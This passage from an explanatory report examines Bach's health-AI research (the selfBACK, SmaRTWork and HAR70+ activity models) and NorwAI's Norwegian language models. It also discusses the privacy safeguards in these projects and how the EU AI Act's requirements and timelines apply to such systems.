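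It is less clear why the system failed. NTNU had described a "large database" of past patients, but the trial version held 105, covering neck, shoulder, back, hip, knee and complex pain. That averages fewer than 18 patients for each of the six kinds, and the system added no cases during the trial. Perhaps the physiotherapists again paid little attention to the advice, although that would explain a lack of benefit better than a loss of function. The treatments may also have limited the results. If most have small effects, even better software for choosing among them couldn't achieve much.

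### SmaRTWork: more privacy, less oversight

SmaRTWork is an app for people on sick leave with back, neck or widespread pain. Aasdahl and colleagues plan to randomly assign 298 of them to the app plus usual care or to usual care alone, and to measure how long they take to return to work for at least a month without medical benefits. Recruitment was due to begin in autumn 2026 and each participant's follow-up lasts a year, so the main result can't be available before late 2027.

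The trial will show whether the app helps people get back to work, which the earlier trials left open because people can return to work while still in pain. The researchers based its size on a large effect, roughly a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of people who have not returned to work within a year. Given selfBACK's record, the app might well have a benefit too small for the trial to detect reliably. And because the control group again gets no app, a positive result would not show that the case-based reasoning was responsible.

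Clinicians have a smaller role here than in the 2018 dashboard. They refer patients to the study, and a clinician on the research team checks by telephone that each patient can safely take part. Patients then use the app on their own, and decide how often to use it and when to stop. The app sends nothing to health personnel or to Nav, the Norwegian welfare agency, and patients whose pain gets worse must contact their own doctor or therapist as usual.

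This arrangement protects privacy. Participants report on their stress, sleep and health beliefs every week, and many would hesitate to do so if the agency that pays their sickness benefit could read the answers. The drawback is that no clinician sees the weekly plan or notices when the answers get worse. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for advice about walking and stretching, given after a screening call, but it would be a poor one for drug doses.

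Some participants can also get help from Nav, through a separate part of the study. If the first questionnaire reveals, for example, a conflict at work or money problems, a researcher telephones and offers to pass the information to the participant's caseworker. The researcher does so only if the participant agrees. Consent matters a good deal at this point, because Aasdahl and colleagues acknowledge that the type of benefit a person receives may change after such contact. (It also complicates the trial, since some of the people with the app will have had help from a caseworker as well.)

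The other safeguards are more routine. Participants sign the consent form with electronic identification and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Their data go to a protected server in Bach's department that only a limited number of researchers can access, and the team has completed a data protection impact assessment. The team says it collects only the data it needs, but these are extensive and include exact dates of sick leave from Nav's register. If the app works, the researchers will follow participants in the registers for up to ten years.

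The developers also had to fix security vulnerabilities in the app's code before they could reuse it. Protecting patients' privacy requires funding for maintenance long after they give consent, because an app that was safe in 2020 may not be safe in 2026.

### Teaching a machine to recognise walking

People are poor judges of how much they sit and walk, which is a problem for any system that gives advice on activity, but sensors can help. In HUNT4, the fourth round of a long-running health study of the population around Trondheim, participants wore two small motion sensors, one on the thigh and one on the lower back, for about a week. Atle Kongsvold, Bach and colleagues (2023) used data from 23,993 adults to examine whether statistics could correct the bias in self-reported sitting time.

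A motion sensor records only acceleration. To recognise walking or lying down from that data, a model needs examples labelled with the correct activity. Aleksej Logacjov, Bach and colleagues (2021) made such a dataset, called HARTH, with 22 adults who wore the two sensors and a chest camera for about two hours of ordinary life. The researchers then went through the video frame by frame and labelled the sensor data with what each person was doing.

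Twenty-two people are a small sample for measuring a population, and they were mostly young and healthy. An old man with a walking frame moves differently, and if the model classifies his slow steps as standing, it will repeat that error all week and for everyone who walks as he does. Measuring more people won't average the error out. Astrid Ustad, Logacjov and colleagues (2023), a team that included Bach, therefore filmed 18 people aged 70 to 95, from fit to frail, and tested the existing model on them.

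The earlier model was right 91% of the time. HAR70+, a new model also trained on older people's data, reached 94%. For people with walking aids, accuracy rose from 87% to 93%, which removes almost half of the errors. The gain is important because a few minutes of walking a day may matter most for frail people, though 18 participants can't represent every way of walking in old age. In a 2024 conference talk, Bach and two colleagues asked whether children and adolescents also need their own models.

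A hospital buying such a model would want to know that it did worse for people with walking frames, but the 91% average doesn't show this. The researchers found out because they had recruited such people and reported their results separately.

Labelling also intrudes on privacy. A camera worn on the chest films the inside of the wearer's home and anyone who is there, which reveals far more than acceleration data. The researchers needed the video to produce the labels, but the datasets they released contain only the sensor signals and the labels. Anyone can download these datasets and use them to check or improve the models.

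The population data are under tighter control. HUNT's participants gave written consent for their data to be used in medical research and linked with health registers, and they can withdraw that consent. Researchers must apply to the HUNT Research Centre for the data and obtain ethical approval for their project. Vegar Rangul, Kongsvold and colleagues (2026) published a profile of HUNT4's activity and sleep data, and NTNU lists the profile among Bach's publications. It appeared in a journal series that describes what datasets contain and how outside researchers can get access to them.

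HUNT's consent is much broader than SmaRTWork's, which covers a single trial. A participant who put on the sensors in 2018 could not have known which models researchers would train on the recordings years later. The broad consent allows studies that nobody had planned. One such study, by Rayane Haddadj, Nordstoga and colleagues including Bach (2025), found that people who walked more had a lower risk of chronic low back pain. But participants must rely on the ethics committees and the research centre to turn down uses that participants would have objected to.

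## What is Bach's position on generative AI and EU regulation?

Bach supports the development of Norwegian language models. She thinks research on trustworthiness is important because of the EU's AI Act, the 2024 regulation that sets requirements for AI systems according to their risk. She says little more than this in her published remarks, and does not endorse or criticise any particular provision of the Act.

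### Bach's own words

In autumn 2023, when NorwAI's interviewer asked Bach, the centre's new research director, about important work there, she named its programme on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can generate new text. She called the programme "an extremely timely project" and added that "with the European AI act coming", the centre's work on trustworthiness and AI's position in society was "both interesting and important". Later she said that NorGPT, the Norwegian model NorwAI had previewed that August, had the potential to become national infrastructure.

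Bach could think that the law makes her centre's work important without thinking it a good law. The Act also had no final text at the time. The European Parliament and the member states' governments reached their compromise on 9 December 2023, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*, a Norwegian guide to EU legislation. On infrastructure, Bach did not say who should own or pay for such a model.

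Bach wrote about generative AI again in April 2026, in an article for NorwAI (2026) on the centre's spring forum. Her lesson from the talks on AI in organisations was that success depends as much on people, workflows and competence as on the models. She also wrote that a tutorial had underlined "the importance of national language resources". The article mostly summarises other people's presentations, so it is weaker evidence of her opinions than an essay would be. But she chose what to emphasise, and the point about workflows fits the experience with SupportPrim, which physiotherapists used mainly to back up their own choices. The article doesn't mention the AI Act or any other law.

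That June, Bach sat on a panel at a language technology conference in Trondheim. Benjamin Kille, who chaired the local organisation, said in NorwAI's *Three days of Computer Science at NLDB 2026* (2026) that the panel had discussed how the rising costs of using commercial models "highlight our dependence on Big Tech". He did not say which panellist made the point.

### Two panels on innovation

NorwAI lists Bach as a speaker at two panels in 2025 that came closer to policy. One was on 12 August at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival. Its title in the programme translates as "Research-driven innovation in AI: how do we strengthen it together?" NorwAI organised the 45-minute session with Visual Intelligence, a research centre at the University of Tromsø, and others.

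The other was "Governance for Innovation", on 13 November at a summit in Delft. According to Mondai's *Global AI Policy Research Summit 2025 Delft* (2025), the panel was to discuss how participation and collaboration could foster "a narrative that aligns governance and regulation with innovation". Mirko Schaefer of Utrecht University moderated. The other panellists were Ley Muller of Women in AI Governance and David Lewis of Trinity College Dublin, who works on international standards for trustworthy AI.

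The programmes list the subjects of both panels but not Bach's answers. Her years of designing software with clinicians may explain the Delft invitation. They aren't evidence of her views on regulation, because involving users in software design differs from involving citizens in writing rules.

### NorwAI's case for Norwegian models

NorwAI has been much more explicit than Bach about why Norway should build language models. NorwAI's *The demand for Norwegian Models* reports that organisations that approached the centre had two main concerns about commercial models, the handling of sensitive and copyrighted data and the models' poor Norwegian. A model that runs on an organisation's own computers addresses the first concern, because a hospital, for example, can use it without sending patient records to a company abroad.

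Gulla, Liu and Zhang (2026) add in *NorwAI's Large Language Models* that relying on systems trained in English can lead to bias and a loss of linguistic nuance, and that local models help secure "national digital sovereignty". The argument is theirs, since they list Bach as a contributor to the technical report and not as an author.

Jon Atle Gulla, NorwAI's director, and Sven Størmer Thaulow, who chairs its board, extended this argument in February 2026. Their article, *Norway Shouldn’t Just Test AI Models*, replied to two writers who wanted a national agency to test the AI models Norway relies on. They agreed that Norway needs to test models but argued that people who have never built one can't fully understand how models fail. They also argued that small models for one field, such as health care, are safer than general ones because their training data are "known and controllable" and specialists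 can test them against professional standards.

Thaulow and Gulla also wrote that a generic American model can "never" replace a health model built with Norwegian clinicians. This is stronger than the evidence allows. Gulla had reported in 2025 that international models did not understand Norwegian medical terms well enough, but such models improve quickly. In October 2025, Hemit, the hospitals' IT organisation, wanted to test whether smaller Norwegian models perform better than large international ones, according to NorwAI's *News Archive 2025* (2025). Thaulow and Gulla also lead a centre that would benefit from the investment they call for.

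### Where the models stand

NorGPT was the first generation of the model family NorwAI now calls NorLLM. The table shows the largest model from each year's release. Parameters are a model's internal numbers, and tokens are words or parts of words.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Starting point | Tokens in NorwAI's training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NorGPT-23B | 2023 | 23 billion | None | 25 billion |
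| NorwAI-Mixtral-8x7B | 2024 | 47 billion | A model from the French company Mistral | 51 billion |
| NorwAI-Magistral-24B | 2025 | 24 billion | A newer Mistral model | 88 billion |

The claim about known training data applies only partly to the two later models, because they were built on Mistral's models. NorwAI knows what text it added, but Mistral chose the text the originals learned from. A hospital that adopts a model built on the 2025 version therefore gets more control over where its data go than over what the model learned before NorwAI trained it further.

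NorwAI has also had trouble with its own data. The 2023 training text included tweets and Reddit posts, which the team removed the following year. In *Large Language Models in 2025 and Beyond*, Gulla acknowledged that the published models had been trained on more copyrighted text than the centre had hoped, and promised a new model with a clean dataset. Gulla and colleagues now report that the share of copyrighted material has fallen substantially.

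By their own counts, the share of Norwegian text written in Nynorsk, the less common of Norway's two official written forms, fell from 5.2% in the 2024 collection to about 3.2% in the 2025 collection. The 2025 collection has only 7% more Nynorsk but about 75% more Norwegian text overall. They write that the share rose from 1.1% to 5.2%, which leaves out the 2025 collection.

The models are free to download, but only organisations, companies and students in the Nordic countries may use them, for research and experiments. Gulla and colleagues warn that they have not specifically trained any of the models to avoid toxic or offensive output, and that users must check the results themselves. Gulla had said in 2025 that the centre had the resources for only limited work on alignment, which means training a model to behave as people want. NorwAI's models are therefore not yet fully trustworthy by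 the standards the centre's research promotes, even if they give users more control.

Gulla has never presented them as replacements for the large international models. In September 2025, Gulla said in NorwAI's *A new NorLLM roadmap* that the centre was moving from training general models to adapting them for particular fields. By June 2026, NorwAI, Hemit and St. Olav's hospital in Trondheim were testing specialised models in hospital work (NorwAI, 2026). The National Library of Norway has launched its own Norwegian models, called Borealis. Sigma2's *Norwegian language models Borealis and the compute behind it* also argues that Norwegian models can't match the largest ones in size, but one refined for a single field can outperform a far larger model in that field.

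TrustLLM is a European project with related aims. According to CORDIS's *Democratize Trustworthy and Efficient Large Language Model Technology for Europe*, it began in November 2023 with EU funding and set out to build an open, "trustworthy and factual" model, first for the Germanic languages, which include Norwegian. Cooperation across borders also eases a shortage of text. In NorwAI's *We need a Norwegian language model*, Thaulow supported a joint Germanic model because Norway's own resources might not be enough.

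The centre's annual report, NorwAI (2024), presents TrustLLM as "an answer to Generative AI hallucinations". A hallucination is a fluent but false statement. Language models can produce them because they learn to generate likely text, which may not be true. TrustLLM's developers aim for factual accuracy instead of leaving users to catch errors, but only tests against known answers can show whether they have achieved it. Bach's case-based systems avoid this fault because they retrieve past patients' cases instead of inventing them, though they may retrieve an unsuitable case.

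### What the AI Act requires

The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. It places heavy duties on high-risk systems and lighter ones on chatbots, whose providers must make sure users know they are dealing with a machine. For most other software, it adds no duties beyond a general one to train staff.

Under the text adopted in 2024, a system can be high-risk in two ways. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including assessing whether someone is creditworthy, so it would cover the mortgage program described earlier. Annex I covers AI in products that already need outside certification, including many medical devices. A system like SupportPrim would probably fall under Annex I if a company sold it to clinics. The Act largely exempts research, but that exemption ends when a research system becomes a product. According to Bach's biography for the Delft summit,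 selfBACK's results are "currently being developed as a product".

Three of the high-risk duties are directly relevant to Bach's research. The data governance rules require developers to use data that represent the people on whom the system will be used, and to check for biases. The activity model that performed worse for people with walking aids illustrates the problem these rules address.

The transparency rules require developers to make a system clear enough for its users to interpret the output, and to tell them how accurate it is and where it is likely to fail. They don't prescribe a method of explanation, such as counterfactuals or similar cases. A separate article gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that seriously affect them, but only for uses listed in Annex III. This right would cover the rejected mortgage applicant but not a patient whose physiotherapist followed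 a certified medical device. The applicant would be entitled to an explanation of the main elements of the decision and the AI's role in it, but not to a full account of how the model reached its output.

For human oversight, the Act requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Developers must also help them stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine. The Act has no matching requirement about people ignoring good advice, a possibility raised in SupportPrim's interviews.

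The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which may apply to NorwAI's language models. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set a rough threshold of 10²³ arithmetic operations in training for such models. A common estimate is six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 3.5 × 10²¹ for NorGPT-23B, or 3.5% of the threshold. For the 2025 model, NorwAI's added training comes to roughly 1.3 × 10²². Someone who adapts another company's model generally takes on the duties of a general-purpose model provider only if the extra training exceeds a third of the original's, or about 3.3 × 10²² if the original figure is unknown. NorwAI therefore probably doesn't have these duties. This gives some support to Terje Brasethvik's 2024 comment to NorwAI that smaller models "meet European laws and regulations better". A hospital product built on such a model could still be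 high-risk under the Act.

### When do the rules apply?

Under the original plan, shown in a 2024 timeline from Digdir, Norway's digitalisation agency, the bans were to start in early 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in the third quarter of that year. High-risk duties were to follow in the third quarter of 2026 for Annex III and a year later for Annex I. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties to no later than December 2027 for Annex III and August 2028 for Annex I, partly because the technical standards that developers need were not ready. The 2024 timeline is therefore no longer reliable for those duties, and developers should check the current text of the regulation.

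Norway is outside the EU but takes part in its single market through the European Economic Area, so it needs a national law to put the Act into effect. In 2025 the Ministry of Digitalisation and Public Governance consulted on a draft and on whether Norway should ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI. Legal scholars replied on 30 September in the University of Oslo's *Høringssvar* (2025), commenting on how much freedom the Act leaves Norway and how it relates to the convention. The Norwegian law was still a draft two years after Bach described the Act as "coming".

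The draft national law does not bind Norwegian developers, but other laws already do. Digdir lists data protection, equality, copyright and public administration law among the existing rules that apply to AI. A Norwegian company that sells an AI system in the EU must also follow the AI Act there, regardless of the national law's status.

### Do such rules build trust or burden small developers?

Supporters of regulation argue that it makes adoption easier. A hospital can't inspect every supplier's data and tests, so common requirements give it some assurance and protect careful suppliers from less careful competitors. At a session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #288 An AI Policy Research Roadmap for Evidence-Based AI Policy*, several speakers argued that good rules speed up innovation because companies know what is required of them. The argument depends on whether the rules test what buyers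 care about. As SupportPrim showed, transparency and clinician control don't guarantee better results for patients.

The main counterargument is that compliance has large fixed costs, which are harder for a start-up to bear than for a large technology company. Documentation, risk management and certification take much the same work whether a product has a hundred users or a million. Small developers might abandon useful products, leaving hospitals more dependent on the large companies from which NorwAI wants independence. NorwAI itself lacks resources for alignment, which makes this concern credible. The Act offers small companies some relief, including simpler documentation and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can test products under a regulator's guidance.

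Bach has not publicly taken either side. Brasethvik came closer to the dispute while standing in for her in 2024, when he said that a large national or Nordic model would have to wait until "legislative and regulatory uncertainties find their solution". Opponents of regulation could cite this as proof that rules hold back development, while supporters could cite it as proof that developers need clear rules soon. On the supporters' reading, postponing the high-risk duties also has a drawback, because small companies get more time to prepare but must wait longer to learn exactly what the rules require.
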